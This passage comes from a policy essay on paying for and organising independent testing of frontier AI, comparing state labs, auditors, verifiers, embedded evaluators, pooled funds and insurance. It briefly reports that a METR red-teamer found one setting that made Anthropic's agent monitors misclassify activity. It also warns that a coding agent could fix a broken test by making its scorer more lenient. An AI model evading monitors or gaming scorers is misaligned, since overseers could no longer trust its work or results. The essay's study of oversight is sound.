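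Most of the new technical posts would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Anthony Duong, a software engineer who contributes to Inspect, estimated that he would need about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, to replace an industry salary. He is only one engineer, and a leading AI developer might well pay more. In March 2026, NIST (2026) asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

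Developers rarely publish what they spend on testing, so computing may be the clearest comparison. The proposed American increase includes about $1.8 million for equipment. METR's review of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, so five such reviews, if paid for, would cost more than the whole equipment increase. A developer pays only the running cost of its own model, while an outsider needs either a large budget or free access from the developer.

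### Are public tools out of date?

When a new model requires changes to the Inspect framework, the maintainers seem to make them within weeks. Exceeds AI, which automatically summarizes code changes, lists Gemini 3 features among Inspect's updates for November 2025, the month Google released that model. One automatic summary is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the maintainers' frequent updates in October 2026. The developer's own engineers, however, can start work before the model is public.

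Support for new agents has depended more on luck. Duong added support to Inspect for running Google's Gemini command-line agent and for Gemini's ability to operate a computer. He did much of his work without pay, and it is unclear who would have done it if he hadn't.

New tests can also be added quickly. HiL-Bench, which checks whether agents know when to ask a person for help, was in the June 2026 catalogue in UK AISI's *Evals*, about two months at most after its creators described it in an April paper. HiL-Bench and many other recent tests came through the package that connects Inspect to Harbor, so nobody had to rewrite them. Meridian Labs based that package on Duong's code.

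The catalogue can't show how many useful tests are missing, and a listing doesn't guarantee quality. It has two versions of SWE-Bench Pro, only one of which describes measures to stop agents finding the answers in old code or on GitHub. Two testers could therefore report SWE-Bench Pro scores from Inspect after running different versions of the test.

Models also master tests quickly. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) collected published results and counted a test as mastered once any model had scored 80%. Nearly all the tests from before 2025 had reached that score. Models took no more than 18 months to reach it on SWE-bench Verified and about eight months on SWE-Bench Pro. If a test like SWE-Bench Pro took two months to reach the public collection, it would have six useful months left.

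The 80% mark is arbitrary, though, and models may be unable to score much above it on a test with many broken tasks. Testers also use old tests to check that they have connected a new model properly, because a leading model that fails school arithmetic probably has a faulty setup. The presence of old tests in Inspect Evals is therefore weak evidence of neglect, but somebody still has to keep them running.

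The framework is reasonably current, but the quality checks are behind. An evaluator can get a new test running in Inspect within weeks, yet may not know whether the score is reliable.

### Volunteers and developers

Volunteers wrote many of the tests in Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact organised the volunteers into five-week groups, each with one manager and five to ten engineers. AISI paid for maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for coordinating the groups. This was a cheap way to add tests, but someone had to review each new test and repair it after the volunteer left.

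Experienced volunteers are more valuable, but a government can't plan its testing around people willing to work for so little. Duong wrote 56 changes that the maintainers accepted into Inspect and related projects over seven months. He had two grants of $10,000, then worked unpaid for five months while looking for long-term support. Spread over the seven months, the grants come to less than $2,900 a month, about a fifth of his estimate of industry pay.

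AI developers also contribute to public tools. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire counted more than 50 contributors to Inspect in November 2024, including some from frontier labs. A developer has a good reason to help a public framework run its model correctly, because a faulty connection can lower the model's score. It has less reason to close a loophole that raises the score. But developers also compete with public projects for engineers. One engineer at Arcadia Impact was planning to divide his time between Inspect Evals and contract work for Anthropic.

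### Tests written by AI

Anthropic's Bloom starts from a written description of one behaviour, such as flattery. Models then generate situations that might provoke it, play them out and score the transcripts. An evaluator can generate new situations when the old ones become familiar, which makes the test harder to memorise.

Other tools produce programming tasks. The Inspect catalogue has about 5,000 tasks generated by SWE-gen, spread over five groups of programming languages. SWE-smith can make tasks from any Python project. CAISI has used language models for a smaller part of the job, filling an imitation Google Workspace with thousands of realistic files to test whether attackers can hijack an agent.

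Tasks written this way are cheap to produce but expensive to check. One person spending half an hour on each SWE-gen task would need about a year and a half to review them all. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had at least six engineers review each problem. An evaluator could instead check a random sample and discard the whole set if too many were broken, but would still not know which of the unchecked tasks were bad. The model that generates Bloom's situations may also be better at provoking some developers' models than others.

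AI may help more with repairs. When a software update breaks a test, an agent can fix the code, run it and compare the new score with the old one. Inspect Evals already uses a language model for the first review of each change. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages contributors to use coding agents and asks the agents to write down anything they are unsure about, but a person must review and test the code before submitting it. That division of work seems right for now, since an agent could also restore the old score by making the scorer more lenient.

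### Steadier public money

AISI knows its approximate budget until 2030, but it was funding Inspect Evals through a contract that Arcadia Impact described as having three-month terms. A team funded three months at a time will struggle to hire good engineers or start a repair that takes six months. Three posts costing £360,000 a year would take up 0.6% of AISI's planned budget.

AISI might recover much of that cost through time saved by its own staff. If 18 government evaluators each lost a tenth of their working hours to repeated checks, the lost time would equal the 1.8 posts that Arcadia Impact could not fund. AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff.

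Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone draws on one well-funded collection, a mistake in a shared test can spread to everyone's results, and some important abilities that the collection doesn't cover may go untested. A funder could limit the risk by paying for careful checks on the few dozen tests that governments use most, and for a second group to occasionally rebuild one from its original description.

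The American centre first needs a more secure budget of its own. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorise CAISI's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

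## Proposals for dividing the work

A larger budget would let the American centre run more tests, but someone would still have to decide which tests a government should build and which it should leave to others. Researchers have proposed criteria for that decision. They have also designed systems in which outsiders do most of the testing. A major difference between these systems is who hires the tester.

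### Matching tests to builders

In January 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues compared four ways to develop a test. A state institute working alone can use classified information and stay independent of AI companies, but the work is expensive and does little to help other testers develop. Contractors add expertise, though the institute must coordinate them. Grants to outside groups encourage experiments but give the government less control over quality. An AI company has the experts and can work cheaply, but it benefits from a favourable result.

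To choose between these, Thurnherr and colleagues use nine criteria to sort possible builders in two steps. The government first asks who could build the test, given the skills, security clearance, money and model access it needs. It then asks which of those candidates should build it, based on their speed and independence. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the government also asks whether officials could tell if the finished test didn't work.

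The criteria give very different answers for a test of help with biological weapons and a test of ordinary coding:

| Criterion | Biological weapons | Ordinary coding |
|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Rare, and partly inside government | Common |
| Sensitive information | Possibly classified | Little beyond the answers |
| Urgency | High if no good test exists | Low, since many tests exist |
| Incentive to prevent harm | Stronger for a government than for a seller | Customers soon notice a bad product |
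| Model access | Deep, without safeguards | The public version is usually enough |
| Cost | High if specialists must write and mark it | Moderate |
| Skill in testing methods | Developers know their own models best | Widespread |
| Ease of checking the test | Low while the questions are secret | High, because anyone can run the code |

A company or an independent group could build the coding test, and a government would add little. Who should build the weapons test depends on the method, even though the danger is the same. Thurnherr and colleagues would have public bodies build a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced weapons, using nearly complete access to the model. To study how much a model helps people who have only unclassified information, they would have governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to build some tests that others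 can verify.

The criteria also conflict, because classified questions favour a government builder and the need for deep access favours the developer. If neither has everything the test requires, the first step rules out both. Thurnherr and colleagues still conclude that public bodies can build the weapons test, but this depends on companies giving them access, which British officials could not count on in September 2026.

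Urgency can conflict with independence. Suppose a new model might be able to guide a novice through laboratory work that earlier models could not, and no existing test covers this ability. The developer could write a rough test in two weeks, while a state institute would need six months. The urgency criterion favours the developer and the incentive criterion favours the government, but the scheme does not weight them. A reasonable compromise would be to use the developer's test at once, give the institute all the questions and transcripts, and replace the test when the institute's own is ready.

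For coding, the main conflict is between letting others check the test and keeping the answers out of training data. A company might also use the same test to judge whether a model could automate AI research. It would then benefit from a low score, so outsiders would have less reason to trust a test it built itself.

### Lessons from nine other industries

Thurnherr's group adapted its scheme from *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of eight American auditing systems and one European one. The study divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies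 are heavily involved in all three jobs. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the government checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in AI tests that concern critical risks and need deep access or sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could handle simple benchmarks, reviews of company governance and most security audits. This division is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited because the study describes what governments do without measuring whether it works, and each system has its own political history.

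The study describes one case, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, in particular detail. Everyone involved helps develop the audits. Public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. Stein and colleagues rate the potential harm, the sensitivity of the information and the concentration of the market as high.

The first two ratings would suit a test of help with weapons. Market concentration also looks similar, although the figure for AI is an assumption. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. Stein and colleagues assume two AI developers with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5%:

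2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875

The figure for nuclear power is 1,500. With so few developers, a regulator could realistically inspect every one.

In other ways the comparison is poor. A nuclear inspector can check a plant against more than 2,000 pages of international standards, while AI testers are still working out how large a token budget to use. A plant also changes slowly, whereas leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The nuclear audit also checks a plant's defences rather than what a product can do. It is more like an audit of how well an AI company protects its models from theft, but Stein and colleagues would leave most security audits to private firms.

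Stein and colleagues' staffing estimates need similar caution. They scale the 40 or so public employees who work on nuclear cybersecurity up to between 1,250 and 2,000 for an AI industry worth $25 billion. If the scaling is proportional, the original market was worth only $500 million to $800 million, so a small change in how they defined it would change the estimate a lot. They scale aviation's 1,800 employees down to between 600 and 900. They call these figures rough and conclude only that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff. AISI is much closer to that size than the American centre is.

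### A state laboratory

The design closest to the nuclear case is a public institute that builds its own harness, hiring contractors where it needs them. Taxpayers fund it, though Stein and colleagues suggest adding industry fees. The government decides who does the testing and can withhold the results. Britain and the United States have both tried this, but without a legal right to test models before release.

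Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a state institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding, and politicians could also suppress its findings. They propose that the institute help other testers as well as run its own tests. It could negotiate model access for them and perhaps take on some of their legal liability for a few years. This would make outside testers less dependent on developers' goodwill, but only if developers had to negotiate with the institute.

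### Private auditors with deep access

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, commercial and nonprofit, that would choose their own measures and examine the whole company. Their audits would include how the company uses models internally, how it protects them from theft and how managers make safety decisions. Each conclusion would lapse when its assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Directors and executives would see the full report, and regulators sometimes would, but the public might get only a summary or a redacted version.

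The company under audit would normally pay for the audit, an arrangement that has failed badly before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people can move between auditors and AI companies, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. They model this body on the one that oversees American accounting firms. It could punish careless work, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable accredited firm. They therefore also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

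Companies may also need a reason to hire auditors. Brundage suggested to Fortune (2026) that large customers could demand audits before buying a model. An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for customers

Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a more formal market. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses "independent verification organisations" to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers who choose to take part get a mark of trust and clearer legal protection. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of the scheme's creators compares verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of the company's promises.

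Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five such organisations. Accounts differ on whether California's SB 813 became law. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September 2026, with voluntary licences for verifiers, while the Institute for Law and AI describes a version that would have protected developers from lawsuits and says it failed. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to undergo verification twice a year.

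*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, in AI Frontiers, presents the institute's argument against this design. Developers would typically select and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

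Shopping around can produce a wrong result even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each of five verifiers independently has a 20% chance of approving an unsafe model by mistake. A developer that tries them one after another until somebody approves has this chance of success:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Supporters can reply that a licence gives the government a way to punish leniency. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence. But revocation would do nothing about honest mistakes. The licensing body would also need to record every attempt, including those the developer abandoned, and publish the failures.

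### Evaluators inside the company

Even an honest verifier will miss some dangers if it sees only a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier in development. Evaluators embedded in an AI company can watch training, question staff and test internal safeguards.

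The first trial took place in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. One of the weaknesses METR found was a single software setting that could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors would probably miss it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

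Since then the arrangement has grown quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

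Developers worry that embedded evaluators will leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. One weakness of the design is that embedded evaluators are there by invitation, so a developer can ask them to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

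The developer chooses the evaluators, and there is no settled way to pay them. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It does not rule out payment, but it does rule out evaluators that a frontier company owns, that do other significant business with the company, or whose pay depends on their findings. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so to judge whether it meets the condition on other business, outsiders would need to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

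Control over publication is just as important. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months, with only narrow redactions, and want serious unresolved problems to go to the company's board. But they also mention an exit clause as one way to reduce a developer's legal risk, which would let the developer withdraw before the findings were published. A company with such a clause could cancel unfavorable reviews and publish only the favorable ones. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

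### A fund that chooses the tester

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers should not choose their own testers. Each leading AI company would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which an independent nonprofit would use to select and pay assessors. A company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Even the smaller payment would roughly equal the American centre's whole allocation for fiscal 2026. Assessors would build or choose the harness from approved methods, and would move to a different company after a set period.

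The proposal is modelled on TÜV, the German network of inspection organisations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The precedent is encouraging, but the boiler owners had a strong interest in preventing explosions on their own premises. AI companies may have less reason to pay for finding dangers that mostly threaten other people. A company that disliked the results could also leave a voluntary fund.

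Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions to the fund compulsory. Testers would bid for each job with a written plan, and a committee would choose between them. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A company could object to a tester with a conflict of interest or poor qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. If the company refused to share information, the tester could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by refusing. Every evaluation would produce a public statement of the overall result and its limits.

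American drug companies have worked under a similar arrangement since 1992, paying fees towards the government's review of their products. But most of the bodies that Kalkar and colleagues describe don't exist yet for AI. If the committee took two months to choose a tester, the developer might already have released its next model. The fund could avoid much of the delay by assigning testers to each developer a year in advance. The fund would also have great influence over the field, so a committee that favoured one school of thought could distort every test. Fixed terms for committee members and published reasons for each choice would help reduce that risk.

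### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law and AI proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers chosen by developers. Before covering a developer, an insurer would test its models or hire someone to do it. The developer would pay for the testing through its premiums, and could still look for a lenient insurer. But an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the claims, whereas a verifier that made the same mistake might lose only its reputation.

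That incentive is weaker for disasters that cost more than the policy covers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If the law requires only $1 billion of cover, the insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year. A test that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to the public but only $500,000 to the insurer.

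Many insurers may not want to cover AI at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they lack the data on past losses they need to set prices. It proposes a national database of AI incidents and federal support for catastrophic losses, similar to the American scheme for nuclear accidents. Federal support would make cover easier to buy but give insurers less reason to prevent the worst disasters. The government could make testing a condition of its support, though officials would then have to decide which tests were good enough.

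Insurance is more promising for common, smaller losses, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files. Insurers would see enough claims to learn which tests predict them, but they might keep the results private because a competitor could use them to set its own prices.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who builds the harness | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who can withhold results | Tried for AI? |
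|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Institute and contractors | Taxpayers, perhaps with industry fees | Government | Government | Yes, in Britain and the United States |
| Private audits | Auditor | Usually the developer | Developer | Developer, within the audit's terms | Partly; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Licensed verifiers | Verifier, to meet public standards | Developer | Developer | Depends on the licence | Connecticut has a pilot |
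| Embedded evaluators | Evaluator, using the developer's systems | Not settled | Developer | Developer can redact, and may be able to withdraw | Yes, since March 2026 |
| Compulsory pooled fund | Tester, using approved methods | Developers, through fees | Fund | Nobody can withhold the overall result | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer or a tester it hires | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | Insurer and developer, unless the law requires publication | No |

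A government could combine several of these proposals. CSIS recommends licensed verifiers alongside its insurance proposals, and if insurers had to pick a verifier from a licensed list, developers would no longer choose their own. A pooled fund could pay for embedded evaluators, who would then have deep access without depending on the developer for their next contract. Testers could share a framework such as Inspect and still write their own tasks, whoever hired them.
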